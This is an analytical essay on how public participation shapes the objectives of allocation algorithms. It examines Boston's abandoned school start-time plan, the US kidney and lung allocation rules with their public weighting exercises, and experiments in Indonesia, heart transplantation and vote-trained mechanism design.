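Boston's software easily met its targets. Each school bus in the city serves several schools in a morning, so the schools have to open at different times, and small changes can be expensive. Moving one school's start time in 2016 unexpectedly added more than $1 million to costs, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Start times had mostly stayed the same since 1990, and 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health and lower achievement in teenagers. Students from poor families tended to have the earliest starts.

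*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a search for a better timetable, carried out with the school district. In autumn 2016, the district had asked parents and staff to rate start times at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. People generally preferred to start between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. Raising the average satisfaction score by one point could take dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

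Another weakness of the survey was that fewer families replied at schools with many disadvantaged students. The modellers also rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This stopped people who gave only high or only low ratings from distorting the average, but it also hid how much was at stake for each person, which is the same difficulty as with Harsanyi's weights. A mother who would lose her job if school opened at 7:15 and a father who finds 7:15 slightly too early could both end up with a 0 for that time.

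The district therefore stopped trying to maximise satisfaction and adopted broader goals it had drawn from a separate round of consultation. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 a.m., fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00 p.m., better hours for schools with many special education students, and savings on buses that it could spend in classrooms. It wanted to achieve all this fairly across the city. The software then searched for the timetable with the lowest weighted sum of measures such as the number of high school students who start too early and the cost of the buses, using weights the district chose. The modellers examined tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked one.

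In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, the district's governing board, unanimously approved a policy that future timetables should pursue these goals, and the district published the new hours. Hours would change at 105 of the 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). The table combines the modellers' figures with the district's figures on elementary pupils, as reported by WGBH (2017).

| | Old hours | Proposed hours |
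|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer because the old hours had favoured white children. The new hours closed that gap by making far more children in every group start school early, including Black and Latino children. The plan would count as a complete success if it were judged only by the difference between groups.

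Boston parents learned their schools' new start times when the list appeared on a Thursday night. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some elementary schools would start about two hours earlier, and working parents worried about paying for afternoon care. Metro US reported that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups argued that the changes would burden families of colour most. At a crowded meeting, one mother told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a press report collected by the parents' group QUEST.

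The district promised on 15 December to reconsider the plan and dropped it on 22 December, about two weeks after publishing it. In a letter quoted in the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), Chang admitted that the new hours had disrupted families more than the district intended.

Neither the protesters nor the people who had answered the survey were a random sample of Boston. WGBH described the parents at one meeting as mostly white, and the teenagers who would have slept longer did not organise a campaign. When the district withdrew the plan, three-quarters of high school students kept their early start, and poor students remained the worst affected. The protest shows that the plan had a serious fault, but not that the old hours were better overall.

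Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district delayed the plan because it involved so much change and because some families protested. They see no fault in the method, since the families' concerns "can be modeled as objectives" and added to the formula. They are right, and their technical appendix describes how to limit change by adding a penalty for every school that changes its start time.

Suppose an elementary school now opens at 8:30. Opening at 7:15 would free two buses, and opening at 8:00 would free one. If the district gives no weight to limiting change, the software chooses 7:15. If the district subtracts 0.4 of a bus for every quarter-hour of change, opening at 7:15 scores 2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0 and opening at 8:00 scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the software chooses 8:00. Limiting change was not among the goals from the consultation, and any weight it had in the final plan must have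 been small, because the plan changed start times at 84% of schools.

The modellers are less convincing when they say that such software lets leaders rely on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of the whims of interest groups. People in Boston had agreed on some general goals but not on the weights, and probably few of them guessed that later starts for teenagers would mean 7:15 starts for small children.

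*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes Boston's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded, and contrasts it with San Francisco, where two of the Boston modellers and a colleague built interactive tools that let people compare possible timetables and see the trade-offs in each. San Francisco adopted new hours for the 2021–22 school year and saved more than $5 million on buses, according to Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. Lian explains the idea behind the tools in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Policymakers know what they want but cannot solve the problem, and the researchers who can solve it do not know what policymakers want, so neither group can write the objective alone.

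The San Francisco case is encouraging but inconclusive. California was about to require later start times by law, so San Francisco, unlike Boston, could not keep its old hours in the long term. It is also unclear how much ordinary families used the tools. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents and principals among the users, while Darden describes the tools as made for policymakers.

### Telling the causes apart

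To find out what went wrong in cases like these, it helps to ask whether each complaint would remain if the system had met its stated targets exactly. If the complaint would disappear, the cause lies in the data, the cut-off or chance. Otherwise, the objective left something out, or the city should not have given the software this job.

| Complaint | If the targets had been met | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
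| Smart Check wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often | Disappears | Data, reweighting or chance |
| Smart Check sent more people to investigators | Disappears | A cut-off that was too low |
| Blameless foreign applicants were likelier to receive a flag | Remains | The choice of fairness metric |
| Blameless parents were likelier to receive a flag | Remains | No target for parents |
| Scoring every applicant is disproportionate | Remains | The decision to build it |
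| Boston's young children would start much earlier | Remains | Too little weight on change |

The two failures that ended Smart Check, the low cut-off and the unrepresentative records, therefore did not come from its objective. Letting welfare recipients rewrite the fairness target every month would not have prevented either one. Fixing the objective in advance did cause the problems that the Participation Council and de Zwart raised, but those problems played little part in the decision to stop.

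The city could have run more tests to separate the technical causes. It could have rescored the pilot applications with a higher cut-off, which would have reduced the number of flags. If women were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, the cut-off could not be the whole explanation. The city could also have had specialists examine a random sample of unflagged applications, and trained a new model on the results. If the bias disappeared, the old investigation records were probably the cause.

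The city also needed more applications to rule out chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the software wrongly flagged 17% of the women and 14% of the men, roughly the reported gap. Even if the software treated both sexes alike, random variation would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the city would need about 4,600 applications, which is about what the extra year de Koning's team wanted would have supplied. The city could have run this longer test like the first, with no consequences for applicants. The gap between Dutch and foreign applicants was reportedly large, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

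In Boston, the test would be to rerun the software with a realistic penalty for changing start times. If it found a timetable that gave most teenagers a later start and moved few young children's start times by more than half an hour, the problem was the objective, which the district could have corrected. If every timetable that helped teenagers forced thousands of small children to start at 7:15, Boston faced a conflict between two groups of families that a better formula could not have removed.

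Boston could have learned which of these was true by publishing two or three draft timetables, with every school's hours, before the School Committee voted. Families recognised the problem within hours of seeing the list, without any child having to start school at 7:15. Amsterdam could not have found the reversed bias this way, because no applicant could have seen it in a draft. It appeared only when the city checked the software's results on new applications.

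## Organ allocation in the United States: weights set with public input

The people who write the American rules for allocating donated organs usually work more slowly than Boston's school district, which published one timetable and dropped it two weeks later. They publish drafts, simulate the effects, take public comments and keep records once a rule is in force. They took from 2003 to 2014 to replace the rule for kidneys, and during that time they proposed an ethical objective and abandoned it after hearing objections.

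### Who writes the rules

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) links transplant hospitals with the organisations that recover organs from deceased donors. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. When an organ becomes available, OPTN software ranks the patients who could use it, and the recovery organisation is supposed to offer it to them in that order. Exchanges between living kidney donors work separately.

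A committee for each type of organ drafts the rules. The OPTN then invites comments from anyone, typically for two or three months. The committee revises its draft, and the OPTN's Board of Directors votes on it. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because the Board can overrule both the public and the committee.

Federal regulations settle part of the objective in advance. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that policies must rank patients by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. The regulations don't assign weights to these aims. They also make an allowance for technology that keeps people alive, according to *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (National Academies, 2022). Dialysis does this for people with kidney failure, so the OPTN had more freedom to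 decide what the kidney rules should achieve.

### Ranking kidney patients by years of life gained

Before 2014, kidneys went mainly to whoever had waited longest. This seemingly fair rule often gave a kidney that could last for decades to someone with only a few years to live, while a young adult received one that soon failed and had to be replaced. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) reported 92,696 people on the waiting list that July.

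In 2004 the Board asked for a study of ranking patients by how much longer a transplant would let them live. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (2008) defines the resulting measure, LYFT, as the difference between a patient's expected median lifespan with a particular kidney and on dialysis. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 12 more years on dialysis and 24 with a transplant, and a 65-year-old would live 5 and 10. A transplant would double both patients' remaining years, but the younger patient ranks higher because they would gain 12 years and the older patient would gain 5.

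The OPTN put the idea to the public in its *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), as part of a score that would also count time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' view in *Moving kidney allocation forward*. They saw some advantages in the plan but found no clear agreement on the role of life-years in it. Transplant programmes objected on practical grounds. A patient's gain depends on the kidney, so the same patient might rank near the top for one offer and far down for the next, and hospitals could not keep every patient's tests up to date in case their turn came.

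People at a public forum in St Louis in January 2009, including kidney patients' groups and surgeons, suggested a simpler rule that would give priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. In 2011 the committee heard that this might break federal law against age discrimination, and it dropped the idea after consulting legal experts. It also rejected a plan to sort patients and kidneys into five quality bands, because waiting times would have differed too much between the bands.

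The committee settled on a compromise that would give priority for the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant, and allocate most of the other kidneys largely by waiting time. *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013) showed the Board what simulations predicted for each option.

| Option | Extra years of life per year of transplants | Transplants going to people over 50 |
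|---|---|---|
| Life-years ranking with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life-years ranking | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus the 20% rule | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| The 20% rule | 8,380 | 52% |

The winning option has about a third of the predicted benefit of ranking by life-years. A defender of fixed objectives could say that consultation gave up 17,414 years of life annually. An older patient could answer that the life-years formula would have taken those years from people like her, who had already waited and had fewer alternatives. The simulation shows this tradeoff, which neither side could have done from principles alone, but it doesn't determine how to weigh the total years of life against the claims of patients like her.

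The survival score still includes age, along with years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. A healthy 50-year-old who has not started dialysis can make the top 20%. However, Friedewald reported that 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top group, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55. People over 55, who made up 46% of the adults waiting, could receive one of the best kidneys only if no patient with priority took it. MDedge's editorial on an earlier version, *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, called that version much better than the life-years plan but said that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones.

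After the last round of public comment, in late 2012, the committee changed some details. It dropped a fixed limit on antibody levels for some patients with blood type B and let each hospital set its own. It also confined a special consent form to the lowest-quality kidneys. Sixteen comments dealt with the survival score, and some objected to its use of age, but the committee left the score unchanged. Eight comments opposed a plan to credit patients for years spent on dialysis before joining the list. The committee kept the plan because it found that removing or capping the credit would disproportionately harm minority patients.

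David Robinson has presented the kidney rules as a lesson in governing algorithms, and later told their story in his book *Voices in the Code*. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an article on his research, describes public input and transparency as key to the overhaul. The OPTN's own record partly supports this, since outsiders did stop the life-years ranking. But the objections the committee describes as decisive came from transplant programmes and legal experts. The patients and professionals at the St Louis forum had steered the committee towards a rule that used age more bluntly than the one it finally adopted.

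### What a comparison across 2014 can show

The new rules took effect in December 2014. The committee had forecast about 8,000 extra years of life annually, better access for ethnic minorities, and more transplants for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. Later transplant records can show who received kidneys, but they are a poor test of the 20% rule because other changes took effect at the same time.

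The dialysis credit is the clearest problem. Someone who had spent eight years on dialysis before joining the list immediately gained eight years of waiting time. Many such patients would have received kidneys soon afterwards, after which the effect would have faded, so first-year figures would exaggerate the permanent change. The credit also complicates comparisons by race. If Black patients received more kidneys after 2014, the cause could be the credit or another new rule, which the committee had included partly to help minority patients, that let people with blood type B accept certain type A kidneys. A shift towards younger recipients would be easier to connect with the 20% rule, although the priority for children changed at the same time.

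Later reforms make long-term comparisons even harder. The OPTN has since restored waiting time that Black candidates lost because doctors estimated their kidney function with a formula that included race. ConsultantLive reported in 2026 that this increased transplants for Black candidates without reducing them for others, though getting onto the waiting list remained difficult.

It is more informative to compare the rules with other ways of allocating the same kidneys. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* reports a comparison of the kidney rules with a lottery and with an algorithm that maximises life-years. The comparison accounts for the many patients who refuse a kidney and wait for a better one. A ranking that ignores refusals can look better in a simulation than it would in a hospital. This method evaluates the rules, but evaluating the consultation that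 led to them would require knowing which rules the committee would have written by itself.

### Replacing categories with a score

In 2018 the Board chose a new framework for all organs, called continuous distribution. Lungs were the first to move to it, in March 2023. The old lung rules sorted patients into 36 categories. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type ranked ahead of one 251 nautical miles away with a compatible but not identical type, even if the second patient was about to die.

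Under continuous distribution, every patient gets a score out of 100:

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉.

Each R is a rating from 0 to 100 on one characteristic, such as urgency, and each W is that characteristic's share of the score. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.6 receives 18.9 points for it. The score is the same kind of objective function as the city's formula for its two flats. Unlike most organisations, the OPTN asked the public about the weights.

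It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare goals two at a time and software converts their answers into percentages. Participants said which goal mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). In an invented example with three goals instead of six, a patient named Grace thinks access for children is twice as important as urgency and three times as important as survival after the transplant. She thinks urgency is twice as important as survival.

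| | Compared with urgency | Compared with survival | Compared with children | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Children | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.82 | 54% |

The software multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides it by the sum of the three cube roots. Grace's answers are slightly inconsistent, because two of them together imply that children count four times as much as survival (two times two), but she said three. The method produces a compromise of 3.3.

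Suppose a surgeon's answers give weights of 60% to urgency, 30% to survival and 10% to being a child. An adult has ratings of 90 for urgency and 40 for survival. A child has 30 and 60, plus 100 for being a child. The child ranks first under Grace's weights, by 73 points to 33, and the adult ranks first under the surgeon's, by 66 to 46. If Grace and three surgeons with these weights take part and each person counts equally, the adult ranks first by 58 to 53. If surgeons and patients count equally as groups, the child ranks first by 59 to 50.

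### Who answered, and what the committee did with the answers

The OPTN's exercise ran from August to October 2020 and took its 196 participants eight minutes on average. Of those participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals, and professionals of all kinds outnumbered patients by about two to one. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, therefore reported the results once with each participant weighted equally and once with each of six groups weighted equally.

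"Patients" was also a broad label. Of 57 described in a committee meeting summary (OPTN, 2020), two-thirds had already had a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for one or had a relative who was. Many lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged people to take part. In response to concerns about this, staff said that informed answers mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable if the purpose is to collect arguments, but less so if the percentages are meant to represent the values of patients nationwide.

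The table compares the public's weights, counting the six groups equally, with the weights the Board received in 2021. The first column comes from Stewart and colleagues (2021), who used past rankings to estimate the weights implicit in the old rules.

| Goal | Old rules, estimated | Public exercise | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
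| Age | 4%, favouring adults | 22%, favouring children | 20%, favouring children |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ in the past | – | 11% | 5% |
| Efficiency, mainly short distances | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The final weights are fairly close to the public's. The clearest sign of influence is the balance between urgency and survival. The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and committee members gave it three times the weight when they first did the exercise. Every group in the public exercise gave survival a larger share than the old score did, and several weighted the two about equally. Staff asked committee members to read the public's comments and compare them with their own answers before repeating the exercise. The committee eventually chose equal weights for the two goals.

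The committee also changed how it measured survival. Participants had been asked about the first year after a transplant, and some wrote that this was too short to judge. After the national transplant registry showed that it could predict five-year survival about as reliably as one-year survival, the committee switched to five years. These objections to the question improved the objective, and a list of percentages could not have recorded them. Another participant wrote that urgency and survival "shouldn't be framed as an either-or", because what mattered was the difference a transplant makes. The abandoned kidney proposal was based on the same idea.

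UNOS, the contractor that ran the OPTN at the time, wanted to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones, so the committee built the rating scales and the public compared the goals. But building the scales also involved ethical decisions. Someone expected to live for half of the next year without a transplant gets about 4 of the 25 points for urgency, while a straight-line scale would give them 12.5. The committee chose a steep curve because losing one day matters more to someone with four days left than to someone with a hundred. This is a good argument, but the choice changes a patient's score by more than most of the differences between the public's weights and the final ones, and the exercise did not cover it.

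The meaning of a weight also depends on the range over which a factor is measured. The 81% weight for distance in the old rules comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the figure would be much lower. Saying that distance matters half as much as urgency therefore means little unless the ranges of distance and urgency are specified.

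### Fewer deaths, for more than one reason

Before the Board voted, the registry simulated six sets of weights. The table shows four of them alongside the old rules, with the committee's choice in the third row.

| Weights | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Urgency counts double, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
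| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |

All six versions cut predicted deaths on the waiting list to between 231 and 280, so most of the improvement came from replacing the old categories with a score rather than from the choice of weights. Weights reflecting the public's preference for long-term survival led to 29 more of these deaths than weights favouring urgency. People may reasonably accept the extra deaths in return for transplants that last longer, but a fall in waiting-list deaths is no evidence that consulting the public saved lives.

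*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies and finds more transplants and lower mortality on the waiting list since 2023. The new score is a likely cause, given the simulations, but other things changed in the same years. A transplant physician commenting on the rules in 2026 mentioned the growing number of donors whose hearts have stopped and new technology for handling organs.

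The simulations also failed to predict a drop in transplants for patients with blood type O soon after the launch. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit almost everyone. The drop occurred because the new rules no longer put patients with the donor's blood type first. The public exercise had not revealed the problem either. The OPTN found it by watching the results, as Amsterdam had found its reversed bias, and corrected the points in September 2023.

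### An emergency change to the weights

In October 2025 HRSA reported that recovery organisations had increasingly skipped patients on the ranked list since the new lung system began. On 20 November the Board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the others proportionally, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The change took effect in May 2026. The Lung Committee had opposed it unanimously, and the public could comment only after the vote.

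Five points sounds like a small adjustment, but the Board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. Suppose two adults differ only in urgency and distance. Without a transplant, the first would expect to live 30 days of the next year and the second 90. The first is at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, and the second at one 400 miles away. The OPTN's published formulas give these points:

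| | First patient (30 days, 1,000 miles) | Second patient (90 days, 400 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Old urgency points | 19 | 11 |
| Old distance points | 7 | 8 |
| Old total | 26 | 19 |
| New urgency points | 18 | 10 |
| New distance points | 4 | 13 |
| New total | 22 | 23 |

The sicker patient no longer ranks first. She used to lose 1.3 points for being 600 miles further away, and she now loses 9. If the Board had raised the weight to 15% but kept the old scale, she would have lost 1.9 points and still ranked first. Most of the increase in the penalty therefore comes from the new scale, although the change to the weight was more prominent.

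The Board had a serious reason to act, because if recovery organisations skip down the list, the patient at the top loses the lung regardless of the points she received under the public's weights. The OPTN hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranking easier to follow, but conceded that the change would not end skipping. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups replied in February that skipping had already largely resolved itself. They also cited the committee's modelling, which suggested that more patients would die waiting, especially those who are hard to match. The committee had wanted the OPTN to enforce the existing rules first.

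Later research supports part of the patients' complaint. A study by the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported in RT Magazine, found that the change would displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates and affect people with blood type O more than others. The 2021 simulations predicted only nine more deaths at 15%, but they used the old distance scale, so they are weak evidence about the current rule.

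When OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) finally opened for comment, one reply came from William Simmons, a Californian with a rare genetic lung disease who had nearly died waiting for his transplant. Two doctors who run the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital warned that the change would hurt older people with scarred lungs, who decline quickly and may need an organ from far away. The Lung Transplant Foundation joined with the International Society for Heart & Lung Transplantation, which criticised the lack of evidence for the change and the use of the emergency procedure. The emergency rule expires in May 2027 unless the Board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

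In the 2020 exercise, the groups together gave efficiency a weight of 10%, and only the staff of recovery organisations rated it much more highly. In a journal article, Valapour and colleagues praise the lung score because the OPTN can adjust each weight to reflect the "contemporary and collective ethos" of the lung transplant community. The Board used this flexibility to adjust a weight against the wishes of the community's own committee.

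Kidneys are not yet allocated by a score of this kind. By 2024 the Kidney Committee had used mathematical optimisation from MIT to choose several possible sets of weights and sent them to the registry for simulation, according to OPTN (2024). HRSA then told the OPTN to stop work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with organs going to patients out of order. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) lists three draft proposals under review that January: a definition of an "offer", a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place, and ways to make members follow the rules. Until the work resumes, the OPTN will keep ranking kidney patients under the framework it introduced in 2014, including the 20% rule.

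## Does participation change decisions? The comparative studies

A convincing test of participation would need a version of the rules written without the public, which the transplant records lack. Experts and the people affected would each write a specification for the same task, using the same data and budget. An agency would then use both and record what happened to people. It should assign people to one specification or the other at random, since agencies that choose participation may differ from others in ways that also affect the results.

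### Four different effects

Participation can change the specification, the decisions, people's welfare, or how fair people think the system is. Researchers often treat these as a single effect, but in the city with two flats, one could occur without the others.

Workshops could lower the weight on shelter stays slightly and Ruth and Omar would still get the flats, but a larger cut would give Omar's flat to Lena. It is harder to say whether that switch would leave people better off. Housing Ruth and Lena prevents 0.50 shelter stays on average, compared with 0.65 for Ruth and Omar, but it might prevent more emergency visits. Applicants might also leave the workshops thinking the city was fairer, even if the same two people got the flats.

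### Neighbours and a formula in Indonesia

An experiment on cash payments in Indonesia comes closest to the full test. The national programme had caused protests about who received money, and over 2,000 village officials had refused to take part. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing recipients in 640 neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each (*Targeting the Poor*, 2012).

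In 209 neighbourhoods, the government used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's spending from things a surveyor can easily check, such as its roof or motorbike. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such formulas, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). In another 214, residents met and ranked every household by deciding where its card should go on a string that ran from richest to poorest. In the remaining 217, residents ranked the households first, and the government then applied its formula to those near the bottom. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and each received about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

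The government counted a household as poor if its members each spent less than about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. By this standard, the formula misclassified roughly 30% of households and each of the other methods misclassified about 33%, a difference of one or two households in a typical neighbourhood. Residents identified the very poorest households at least as well as the formula did. In simulations of a typical programme, the methods did not differ significantly in their effect on poverty. But the residents' lists drew 60% fewer complaints than the formula's, and officials had less trouble handing out the money.

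Local leaders did not seem to be steering money to their friends. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a few leaders could attend, and the error rate was the same as in the other half. Leaders and their relatives were also less likely to get on the list. Tiredness did reduce accuracy. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and residents were more accurate than the formula at the start but got worse as they went on.

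Alatas and colleagues conclude that the difference arose mainly because residents had a different idea of poverty. For example, residents considered a widowed household poorer than others with the same spending. The residents' lists also matched households' assessments of their own poverty more closely than the formula did.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, gives the usual reading of this experiment, that choosing recipients this way "trades accuracy for legitimacy". Accuracy here means agreement with the government's definition. If neighbours put a widow on the list because she has little chance of earning more, the government may count her inclusion as a mistake. By the residents' definition, the formula was the less accurate method.

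The experiment is strong evidence that participation can change decisions and reduce complaints. It is weaker evidence about participatory specification, because residents ranked their neighbours directly rather than helping to write a formula. A single payment of $3 is also too small to show how either method would affect people's lives.

### Scoring policies by the participants' standard

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead judged policies by the participants' standard. They asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between possible results for the whole American heart transplant system, such as more years of life gained or fewer deaths on the waiting list. Each person answered about 40 questions. On average, participants gave 37% of the weight to years of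 life gained per donor, 28% to survival on the waiting list and 19% to transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. The researchers then trained a policy to maximise the weighted total and simulated it on records from April to December 2019.

An allocation made with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients would score 1. The existing rules scored 0.66 and the learned policy 0.95. A simple rule that required no consultation, giving each heart to the patient with the most years to gain, scored 0.92, so about nine-tenths of the improvement didn't depend on the participants' weights. Compared with the simple rule, the learned policy gave transplants to more patients from disadvantaged communities (66% instead of 61%) and gained slightly fewer years of life. To find out what the participants contributed, the researchers would have to run the same software with weights chosen by surgeons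 and score both policies by both sets of weights.

### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) had better comparators but a much more artificial setting. Groups of four played an online investment game. In each of ten rounds, players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% before a referee shared it out. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer.

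Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three standard rules would share it as follows.

| Rule | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to the coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

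The researchers wanted to find the rule that most players would vote for. They trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games, gave each simulated player a vote, and had software adjust the rule by trial and error to win as many of these votes as possible. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

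New players then tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each, without knowing who had designed them, and voted on which to play again for money. The first three experiments involved 4,776 people recruited in Britain and the United States. A fourth experiment tested the rule against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
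|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

The first three rivals are rather weak tests, because nobody designed them to win votes. The fourth is the most informative, because Koster and colleagues built it in the same way as the learned rule and for the same purpose, but without data on how real people play. It did as well as the learned rule when everyone started with the same number of coins. When players started with different numbers, it paid mostly the poorer ones, the richest player stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Data from real players therefore led to different payments and better results for the group.

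This is a narrow kind of participation, though. The researchers decided that the rule should win as many votes as possible, and players could not propose another aim, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone. In the most unequal games, the learned rule got 47% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, so it had no reliable advantage there. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to please a majority could neglect a minority.

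*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that learned a tax policy. The experts who designed it chose its objective, which was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and tested it on simulated workers. It would be fairly cheap to have human players try one rule trained on such an objective and another trained on players' votes.

Other recent work uses simulated participants. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) proposes a participatory framework for decisions about loans and medical treatment, but tests it with preferences that the researchers wrote and varied at random. *AllotNet* tests its model of people's moral judgements on a synthetic population. These tests can show whether software follows the preferences it receives, but not whether consulting real people would change its decisions.

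### What makes a system seem fair

People's votes and complaints partly reflect whether they got the outcome they wanted. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this effect using 579 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that an algorithm was deciding who got a qualification that leads to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the organisation had developed the algorithm, saw its error rates for different groups, and was told at random that they had passed or failed.

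On a seven-point scale, workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair than those who passed. Workers who saw unequal error rates rated it 0.41 points less fair than those who saw equal ones.

The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. But unequal error rates lowered the ratings more if an outside company had built the algorithm, or if the organisation had published a lot about it.

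None of the descriptions mentioned participation, so the study can't show that people don't care about it. The study is more useful as a warning that outcomes can affect ratings. If a participatory formula gave benefits to 60% of applicants and an expert formula to 40%, the difference in outcomes alone would make the participatory formula's average rating about 0.2 points higher. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* found that explanations and a chance to contest decisions increased perceived fairness, but found no evidence that human oversight did.

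Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, gave people real control over a result. Seventy-one people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and a program worked out a fair division. Participants rated the division's fairness on a seven-point scale when they first saw it, after learning how the program worked and what everyone had asked for, and again after their group had a chance to discuss and change it.

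| When people gave their rating | Own share | Result for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| On first seeing the division | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| After the explanation | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.0 | 5.9 |

These are averages for all 71 people. Lee and colleagues report separate figures for people whose first rating was high and those whose first rating was low, but both groups' ratings would tend to move towards the middle anyway.

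The explanation had mixed effects. It reassured some people that others had wanted different things, and showed others that they had done better than their neighbours. Being able to change the division clearly raised ratings, although only five groups did so. Some people tried alternatives and found nothing better. Others liked hearing people's reasons, such as wanting an item for a flight.

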